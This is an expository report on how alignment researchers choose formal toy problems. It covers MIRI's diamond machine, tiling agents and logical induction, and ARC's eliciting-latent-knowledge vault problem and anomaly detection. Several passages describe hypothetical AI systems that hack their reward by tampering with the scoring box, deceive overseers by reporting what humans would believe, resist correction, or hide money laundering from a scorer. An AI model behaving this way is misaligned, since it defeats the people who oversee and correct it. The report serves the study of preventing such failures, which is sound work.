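# Formal toy problems in AI alignment: how they are chosen and how to tell when they no longer bear on the risk

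## What a formal toy problem is and how it can lose its purpose

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of the work consists of experiments on existing models. Other work starts from theory. A researcher picks one feature of the kind of system they are worried about, restates it as a small problem with exact rules, called a formal toy problem, and tries to solve that problem.

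The term "toy" comes from the sciences, where it is not derogatory. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as extremely simple and strongly idealised, but still about some real phenomenon. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each moves to an empty spot nearby if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid has separated into blocks of a single colour, although every agent would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood. No real city works this way, since the model leaves out things like incomes and schools, but people can still learn from it that segregation can arise without strong prejudice.

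An economist who doubts Schelling's segregation model can check it against Chicago. Alignment researchers usually have no comparable check, because the systems they fear most do not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes that AI safety were like car safety, where engineers crash test cars and learn roughly what a real crash would do. He gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI might mislead: the system may only appear to behave well; it may behave well while humans hold power and stop when they don't; weak systems may be poor stand-ins for strong ones, as mice are for people; and nobody has experience with anything far more capable than humans. The worry about weak stand-ins has eased somewhat, though the other three remain. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk of October 2025, counts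 eliciting scheming behaviour among the things researchers now know how to do.

Some tests would also be reckless. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that people should not test by experiment whether AI could cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it could not. Even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. They argue that somebody therefore has to look for theoretical approaches.

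In this report, a toy problem is a simplified, precisely stated problem that researchers study in place of a harder one. The target problem is the real problem or risk they chose it to represent. The link is their stated reasons for thinking that solving the toy problem would help with the target. A theory-first agenda is a research programme that seeks definitions, theorems or algorithms before, or instead of, experiments on current AI systems.

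Almost all failures occur in the link. For example, someone learning to parallel park can practise between two traffic cones. The cones look nothing like cars, and hitting one does no damage, but they preserve the tight gap that makes parking hard. Pulling up along an empty kerb on a real street with traffic is more realistic, but it teaches almost nothing about fitting into a space.

Kovarik and colleagues make the same point with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it points at the Moon's current position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that can settle their dispute needs a direction for the rocket, a Moon that changes position, and a travel time, but it can leave out much else. A model with a stationary Moon always predicts a landing, so it can't test Bob's objection. A model that includes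 the motion but omits the Moon's diameter also can't show whether the rocket hits. The problem with both models is that each lacks something the question depends on, not that they are inaccurate.

### Four ways a link fails

Treating the Moon as stationary removed the source of the danger. Kovarik and colleagues describe an AI counterpart, a model in which the agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". A large part of the worry about powerful AI is that harm comes with no label. It is an abstraction many levels above the physics a machine acts on, and nobody knows how to define it exactly. In the model, the designer can simply forbid the action labelled "harm".

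The error is harder to spot when a modeller leaves out a danger without knowing it was there. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that pursued a theory-first agenda, describes a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit on a physical board. One of the winning designs did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would not have found this design on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, because nobody would have thought to include the tracks' ability to pick up radio.

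A link also fails when the solution relies on something the real case lacks. MIRI's essay has a clean example. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power there is a known procedure that gets very good at this:

1. Treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. Throw out the ones that contradict what the box has done so far.
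3. Weight the survivors by simplicity, and take the actions they predict will score highest.

The procedure works if the box is indestructible. If the machine can reach the box, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be prying it open and fixing the score at its maximum. MIRI itself pointed out this gap.

Aaronson describes a case where it is easier to overlook. When OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, they hoped that theorems about interactive proofs might show how a weak but trustworthy checker could force a powerful but untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. One such theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a checker with little computing power can verify very hard claims by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. But these theorems all require a mathematical statement of the claim being checked. Nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and Aaronson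 asks whether producing it isn't "like, 90% of the problem". He still hopes to get something out of the approach.

In other cases, the toy problem is solved but the mechanism turns out not to occur in real systems. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), a paper on when scientists may trust their idealisations, gives Einstein's static universe and the mechanical ether that was supposed to carry light as examples from physics. In alignment, a conjecture from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, may face the same problem. It says, very roughly, that if a circuit has a striking property that a random circuit would almost never have, there is always a short, checkable reason why. Christiano posed it for random reversible circuits because random neural networks are awkward to handle. Aaronson is happy to think about such circuits but warns that they "might be very different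 from ML models in the relevant respects".

With his student John Dunbar, he then worked out for which random neural networks the question makes sense. The answer depends on a seemingly minor detail, the activation function, which is the simple nonlinear operation that each neuron applies. The question requires that outputs on different inputs quickly become unrelated. In networks exponentially wider than they are deep, this happens only if the activation function averages to zero over bell-curve inputs. ReLU, a very common choice, doesn't meet this condition unless one subtracts a constant. The result moves the toy problem closer to its target, though it still concerns random networks rather than trained ones.

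Experimenters face this doubt too. Some train a model to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, and *Structural proxies* notes that it is hard to tell how representative the constructed case is.

Finally, the kind of AI that a toy problem is meant to represent can change. In its 2015 essay, MIRI concentrated on AI that people would first create as new software, and expected that any highly reliable system would need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. The essay's best-known illustration is the problem of how to program a machine whose only goal is to make diamond. Developers have since produced their most capable systems by training huge networks through trial and error, and they mostly cannot read what is inside them. If a toy problem was linked to the risk by the assumption that designers would write a certain component and need to know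 how, that link is now doubtful.

MIRI described the link more broadly. In the essay, it claimed that the essay's problems would matter for future systems "regardless of their architecture", and compared them to probability theory, which helps people build all sorts of AI although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. That is a fair reply, but the generality has to be shown for each concept, since plenty of mathematics has not proved as general as probability theory. Judgements of relevance also depend on the kind of AI a person expects, which is why, as *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* observes, research that is too abstract for one person can be too concrete for another.

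### Clarifying a concept, exposing an obstacle, yielding a method

A toy problem can serve its purpose without producing anything of practical use. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue from MIRI, is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a researcher, is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she uses cannons because the mathematics of cannonballs already exists and her field can't yet describe curved paths precisely. She also thinks that anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so "the fact that we can't solve it is alarming."

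Beth offers two justifications for the cannonball problem, and they need different tests. If the problem is there to clarify a concept, the test is whether people can afterwards have arguments they couldn't have before. She wants one colleague to be able to say that a certain design does one thing in a certain scenario, and another to be able to show that it does something else. The problem fails this test if everyone solves it and is still as confused as before. Real rockets don't have to resemble cannonballs for it to pass.

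If the cannonball is there to expose an obstacle, the real case only has to be at least as hard as the toy case. It usually is, since reality adds complications, but simplifying can also remove something that would help. Alfonso keeps suggesting that the pilot steer along the way, and a proof that no unsteered rocket arrives would not show that a steered one can't. Similarly, proving an alignment problem unsolvable in a model without human correction does not show that it is unsolvable with correction.

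A toy problem meant to yield a method is the hardest kind to justify, because the method must still work once the omitted details return. Even a method that does may be a small part of the job. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a reply to the dialogue, grants that the theory of trajectories was useful but adds that a Moon landing also took fuel, materials that survive the heat of re-entry, and communications. Many of these were at least as difficult as the theory.

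Reutlinger and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, draw a related distinction between toy models that sit inside a well-confirmed theory and those that stand alone. A model with only the Sun and one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so under certain conditions it can give us an understanding of how the planet actually moves. Schelling's grid has no such theory around it, and they think models like his are sometimes best read as showing how something could possibly happen. There is no well-confirmed theory of highly capable AI, so most alignment toy models stand alone, and the natural default is to read their results as showing that something could happen. Such results are still worth having. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, holds that scientists usually introduce toy models to find out what is possible, and that good ones have historically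 proved more useful than anyone expected.

A researcher whose method has failed can abuse all this by announcing that the method was only ever meant to clarify. John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes how a whole field might slide into such habits. In his example, Alice works on a hard problem and leaves after some months without traction. Bob picks an easier one, gets toy but tangible outputs, and keeps his funding. Others add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem would be impossible without it. Wentworth compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. A later reviewer answered that much of this is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems. Either of them could be right about a given problem, and outsiders can tell which only if the researcher said beforehand what the toy problem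 was for.

### What a proof can check

The best general argument for formal toy problems comes from Aaronson, who spent most of his career on quantum computing. He told Daniel Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress, because either one is "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". Quantum computing had an exact theory, so it did fine for decades without interesting experiments, while deep learning had almost no theory but a lot of data. Alignment had neither for decades, and he thinks progress under those conditions is almost impossible. He advises working on small pieces of the problem that have at least one of the two, as string theorists have done with the better-defined parts of their subject.

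A formal toy problem is such a piece. A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows". Someone will find a wrong step in the proof sooner or later, but nothing in the proof shows whether the assumptions describe the system people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues note that the game-theoretic model of chess is accurate for two people playing chess but useless as a model of war between two medieval kingdoms. Every theorem about chess is equally true in both uses. Beth concedes that proving a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum doesn't assure anyone of where the real one will go. It might mean that someone can add steering jets and have some chance of getting there.

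Data don't escape the difficulty either. In a 2022 blog post, Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, called research on existing systems one of the only ways to get feedback about which safety ideas are promising. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how, concretely, the failures of an image generator would show which methods work on an agent that may be deceiving its overseers. Aaronson's answer, when Filan raised a similar doubt, was that he expects the ability to deceive to grow gradually, with clumsy attempts long before dangerous ones. If it arrived in one jump, he would agree that the situation sounds hopeless. That is a link, stated openly, and it rests on an assumption about how AI develops. (Measurable tasks on current systems, or proxy tasks, need a link of the same kind.)

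A further problem for theory, and perhaps the worst, is that there may be no model both rich enough to inform the argument about extinction and simple enough to yield a rigorous result. Kovarik and colleagues derive a list of features that a model needs to inform that argument, and nearly every feature makes the model more complicated. A rigorous result needs a model simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker are that simple, unlike the real world. If no model meets both requirements, current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real.

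## Choosing a problem by removing difficulties

Choosing a toy problem means deciding which parts of the real one to drop. MIRI's rule, set out in its 2015 essay, is to assume that the challenge is far simpler than it is, for example that computing power is plentiful and the goal is very simple, and to look for problems that nobody could solve even then. Slow hardware and complicated human values can't be what makes the remaining problem hard, because they have been assumed away.

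The rule turns up more problems than a small group can study, and MIRI had only three researchers at the time. It kept the problems that passed three filters:

1. *Tractable*: people can do productive mathematical work on the problem now.
2. *Uncrowded*: ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it anyway.
3. *Critical*: people can't safely hand the problem to a machine until they have solved it themselves.

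Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had already applied much the same filters. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because an active community was working on it. Computer vision fails the third filter, since a capable automated engineer could improve it even if the engineer started with poor vision. The problem of designing a machine that tolerates its programmers' mistakes passes that filter, because nobody should give that job to a machine with a motive to deceive them.

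Their version had a fourth filter, "focused", for work that specifically helps people build aligned systems. They conceded that some of their own topics sounded like general AI theory, and that progress on them might make any intelligent system easier to build. The 2015 list omits this filter.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2015 essay, thought few people would object to the filters. He expected to have to defend the claim that problems found by the rule would matter whatever kind of AI people built. Much of his defence rests on two examples, one about diamond and one about chess.

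### The diamond machine

Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories. They want a program that makes the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They don't care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. According to MIRI, nobody knew how to write this program.

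Roughly, the machine has to model the world from its sensor data, predict what would happen under each plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. The first difficulty is the model, because the brute-force method from the earlier example of the indestructible box uses computer programs as its hypotheses, and each of them is opaque. The machine can run one to predict what its camera would show next, but it can't count the diamonds in the world that program models, because no part of the program is labeled "carbon".

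A reward button avoids this difficulty. A supervisor presses the button whenever the machine seems to be making diamond, and the programmers mark by hand where in the model the reward arrives. But the machine is now working for button presses, and a clever enough machine has better ways to get them than making diamond.

Suppose the programmers do find the carbon atoms in the model. The machine then learns more physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. The term "covalent bond" still has to mean the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein use *ontology identification* for the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that may describe the world in quite different terms.

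It is hard to give an AI even a simple goal, such as making diamond. The complexity of human values, which people often use to explain why it's hard to give an AI good goals, is therefore not the only source of the difficulty.

### Poe, Shannon and perfect chess

An *unbounded solution* is a procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. MIRI wanted to find unbounded solutions first and practical ones later, with chess as its main precedent for this order.

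In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that it must have a person hidden inside. His argument that no machine could ever play chess was wrong, though sophisticated for its time. He reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

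In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play perfect chess. The program lists every legal continuation from the current position to the end of the game and marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. The rules guarantee that every game ends, so the tree of continuations is finite, but it is too large for any computer to build in full.

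Deep Blue beat the world champion in a full match in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper (MIRI counts 46). It used Shannon's concepts, though it searched only part of the game tree. MIRI concluded that someone who can't say how they would solve a problem on an arbitrarily large computer is in Poe's position, and probably isn't ready to write a practical program for it.

That seems right about chess, but chess came with exact rules and a definition of checkmate, so Shannon could be certain that his procedure solved the problem he cared about. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of an aligned AI. The 46 years between principle and practice in chess are also only partly encouraging for theory, since a similar delay in alignment could be far too long if powerful AI arrives sooner. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that in many fields the applications came before the theory, but they wanted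 alignment to be an exception because mistakes there could do so much harm.

### Trusting a successor

People might build a less capable system that designs its own replacement instead of building a superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on whether the first system was right to approve the second. Under MIRI's rule, researchers would make that judgment as easy as possible by giving the first system a simple goal, an environment with known rules, and unlimited time to look for proofs.

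Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this version in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The parent agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor reasons, without knowing in advance what it will do, a requirement they named the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. This rules out the easy solution, in which the parent simulates its successor exactly and checks everything it does. The parent would then have to be the larger of the two, so no machine could ever approve a smarter one.

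Suppose that parent and successor use the same formal system, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. Each takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The first line describes the successor's program. The parent has to prove the second line inside T. Löb's theorem makes that impossible in every case where it would be useful, even though the parent relies on T for its own decisions.

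The theorem is that, for any sentence P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. It therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent, so T proves P.

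Now let P be "this action is safe". If the parent could prove its second line for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The parent can only prove the line for actions that T already proves safe, and if it has to check those one at a time, it gains nothing from trusting its successor. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system whose reliability T can prove, but then that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions, but in 2014 they still listed it as an open problem.

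### Logical induction

A machine that can't prove its successor safe might still consider it very probably safe. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. What a given program will do is the same kind of fact, so an ideal reasoner would already know it, but a real machine may not have time to work it out.

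Soares and Fallenstein had also listed this as an open problem, and two years later a MIRI team published a partial solution (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016). *Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences. A trader is any program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) and decides what to buy and sell at each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits the market.

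Garrabrant and colleagues then construct one:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders.
2. Put each trader on a budget, by scaling down its trades so that it can never lose more than a fixed sum.
3. Merge them into a single trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets. If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
4. Each day, look at what the firm would do at every possible set of prices, and choose prices at which it can gain almost nothing, however the sentences turn out.

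The last step requires showing that such prices exist. Suppose the market adjusts prices by raising the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell. Traders have to respond continuously to prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. Approximating those prices keeps the firm's gain to at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. It never makes more than a dollar in total, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

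*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have only two of them, being computable and being impossible to exploit in practice, and the other ten followed from those two. For example, if nobody has a fast way to predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

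The market can also handle sentences about its own prices, such as "on day *n*, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders buy; otherwise it is false and they sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can tell which side it is on.

The result closest to the Löbian obstacle concerns the reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs. Very roughly, conditional on later being more than 95% sure of a sentence, the reasoner gives it a probability of at least 95% today. The parent could not prove "if T proves it, it is true", but this reasoner can use a similar principle, "if I come to believe it strongly, it is probably true". A logical inductor that starts from the axioms of arithmetic also becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction exists up to any length one can compute. It never becomes certain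 that the axioms are consistent, and it shouldn't, given Gödel's theorem.

None of this yet gives a machine that approves its successor. A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, and doesn't choose actions or even decide what to think about. The *Tiling Agents* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, lists a later post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

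The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. To set a day's prices, it goes through candidate price lists one by one and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences the firm is trading. With 100 sentences, that could mean about 10^30 combinations for a single candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, since it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

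No one can compute how long to wait for good answers, either. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that threshold. Then one could find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever falls below a threshold after its deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence.

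Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can run. The theory's basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning, and they hope their own ideas will spread similarly.

### Questions that only an unlimited reasoner faces

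In the comments on MIRI's essay, Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming lots of computing power might make a problem harder. A machine with vast resources will look very far ahead, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially, so it becomes almost impossible to define which of them are good. Children start with a small model of the world and simple wants, and both grow together. Cannell thought AI could develop the same way, with researchers running experiments to test its safety as it grew.

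Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can choose not to use it, so at worst it doesn't help. He also said he wasn't after exact solutions and would gladly accept an answer full of statistics. He thought researchers were missing some concepts, and compared their position to that of people who built expert systems in the 1970s. Those people could have wrongly concluded that reasoning about a messy world would always take a mass of ad hoc rules, but Judea Pearl and others later found a general theory that replaced a whole class of them. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing the rest.

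Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected that the programmer could walk him through the algorithm. The other answer he considered, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", is much closer to what happened, so he was wrong about how people would build capable AI. But that answer describes well the danger his essay begins with, that people will build powerful systems they don't understand.

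Another commenter objected that although extra computing power may not make a problem harder to solve, it can lead people to ask the wrong question.

An ideal brute-force reasoner looks for the one true model and has enough computing power to rebuild everything in terms of the smallest particles. A limited reasoner switches between several models, using the detailed ones only when the extra precision is worth the computing time. Because it has no single true model, it never has to work out what happens to its goal when such a model turns out to contain no carbon atoms.

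Soares's point about leaving spare computing power unused doesn't address this objection, which is about choosing questions rather than answering them. The diamond problem survives in a different form, as the commenter agreed, because someone still has to make sure the right arrangement of particles counts as carbon whichever model the machine is using. But the commenter expected any general AI to need this ability, so ordinary developers would supply it. If so, the problem fails MIRI's own "uncrowded" filter. Today's language models switch easily between talking about atoms and electrons, which suggests the commenter was at least partly right, but it doesn't show whether a machine's goal would still refer to the same thing after such a switch.

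### Was the Löbian obstacle an artefact?

A similar doubt applies to the trust problem, because the parent and successor reason by formal proof, and a practical AI is unlikely to make most of its decisions that way. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this objection and replied that many of the obstacles carried over to early attempts at combining logic with probability. They added that something like formal proof might be desirable for a machine's riskiest decisions, as it is for autopilot software.

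Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take the opposite view in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, as early as 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the argument that trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that trust is possible. Armstrong had no positive results, while Demski and colleagues sketch some.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning what it will do in every situation it might meet. They assume that only outward behaviour affects utility, so for any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it and has the same utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and has no later self to trust.

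In their second theorem the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but lets it fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other turn, it will press red on this one too. To rule out all such traps, the theorem needs an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, but say that theorems of this kind have "a long way to go before they can provide significant practical advice".

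The Löbian obstacle has therefore become much less convincing as a warning about real machines, but it has been more useful for clarifying the concept of trust. Demski and colleagues now use the same definition of trust to ask when people would be justified in trusting an AI, and when an AI would be content to let people shut it down.

### Choosing by the form of the answer

MIRI's rule picks a problem by what remains hard. Two other researchers in the field start from what a good answer would look like.

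John Wentworth, in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, looks for definitions that still hold under strong optimisation. If someone optimises hard for a measure that only roughly matches what they want, it stops matching. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking its secrets by radio, and ensures that the leaked signal has zero correlation with them. A clever eavesdropper may still recover the secrets using subtler statistics. If the engineer had instead made the *mutual information* between the signal and the secrets zero, the signal would reveal nothing about them, however clever the eavesdropper.

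A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion only if no trader in a very large class can exploit it. But a definition like this protects only the things someone thought to apply it to. For example, Bird and Layzell's circuit picked up a radio signal through circuit board tracks that engineers would be unlikely to think of as an antenna.

In her 2018 learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy demands provable guarantees about learning. A typical one is a bound on *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does than if it had known its environment from the start. She also wants to know how much data and computing the agent needs. Logical induction falls well short of this standard, because nobody can compute how long it takes to give good answers.

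Her standard also runs into a difficulty, because an agent usually has to try things to learn what they do, and ordinary regret bounds therefore assume that it can recover from any mistake. That assumption rules out the accidents that alignment researchers fear most. Kosoy's remedy lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid irreversible mistakes. In 2019 she proved a regret bound for this arrangement in environments with finitely many states and actions, though the guarantee depends on how good the adviser is.

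## Choosing a problem by looking for the worst case

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) also begins with theory, but it chooses its problems differently from MIRI. In *My research methodology*, Christiano starts from what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most techniques can prevent this depends on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works regardless. The method also has to be competitive, since developers will not use a safe method that produces much weaker AI.

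In his worst-case approach, he thinks of a training method that might work, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. He fills in the story's details until they contradict each other or he is convinced that some consistent version exists. If he is convinced, he drops the training method and looks for another.

The story of how a method fails doesn't have to be likely, so a researcher can reject a method in an afternoon without building anything dangerous. This also means rejecting methods that would have worked in the real world, and Christiano accepts that the bar is much higher than usual.

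### The guarded diamond

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the method to a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem's core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. MIRI's diamond machine raised a similar difficulty.

A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. An AI predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has taken the diamond and put a photograph in front of the lens. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the AI has to represent the photograph somehow, so it contains information that people want.

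Suppose they train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would get full marks:

- One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

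The two disagree about the photograph but agree whenever people can tell what happened, and people can only label those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training does not favor a network that tells the truth over one that tells people what they think is true. Hiring more careful people to label harder cases helps up to a point, but a good enough deception will fool them too.

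A natural proposal is to penalise slow reporters, since a reporter that simulates a person's reasoning about the footage has to do extra work, while a truthful one can use what the predictor has already computed. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world so differently from people that translating its representation takes longer than simulating a person. The penalty then favours the reporter that simulates a person over the truthful one. This counterexample is enough for the proposal to fail ARC's test, even if nobody has shown that real predictors are like this.

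The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for better proposals. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC answered other proposals with one or two counterexamples each, and no proposal solved the problem.

The vault problem is narrower than aligning an AI in general. It covers only "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model already has, and it sets aside what people should want the AI to do. But it keeps the most worrying part of the risk, an AI whose actions look fine to everyone checking them.

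### Explanations that are allowed to be wrong

ARC next asked why a model produces an output, rather than what it knows. If someone could explain why the footage usually shows a diamond (because there is one), they could raise an alarm when it shows one for some other reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives a more ordinary example. A financial assistant scores well in training because it makes good decisions. On a new input it gets the same score for a different reason, which is that it has set up a money-laundering scheme the scoring system doesn't detect.

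This requires a precise notion of an explanation. Proofs are precise, but nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. Interpretability researchers give explanations that people can follow but a machine can't check. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explores a middle option called *heuristic arguments*, which are formal enough for a machine to process but can turn out to be wrong.

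The usual starting point is to treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Twin primes, for example, are pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were unrelated, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 cuts it by a quarter, and larger primes make smaller corrections. The revised estimate is about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. This is clearly a good explanation of why there are about 8,000 pairs, even though it isn't a proof.

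The restated problem was easier to work on because researchers could test ideas on prime numbers and circuits, where they could check the answer. But it dropped the aim of making the result understandable to a person, and it left open how to find the explanation for a particular network.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC also needed a reason to believe that good explanations exist. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture is an exact statement of that hope for one kind of circuit. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) states it as follows.

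A reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits may have the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2^(2*n*) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has about one chance in 2^*n* of giving such an output, so there should be about 2^*n* violations. The chance of no violations is roughly e^(−2^*n*), which for *n* = 10 is about 1 in 10^445. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

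If the conjecture is true, very surprising behaviour leaves evidence that a checker can verify. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson think we should then expect to find them inside AI models. Aaronson suspects that when the property holds, it may usually hold for a reason nobody can extract, but he still likes the question because it has an answer.

Dunbar and Aaronson require a neural network's activation function to average to zero over Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. This condition comes from tracking the correlation between the signals that two inputs produce in each layer. The correlation in one layer is a fixed function of the correlation in the layer before. If the signals in one layer are uncorrelated, their correlation in the next is the square of the activation function's mean divided by the mean of its square. For ReLU, which replaces negative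 numbers with zero, the mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the mean square is 1/2. Two unrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, and eventually close to 1. A deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input, so testing it for a rare property is pointless.

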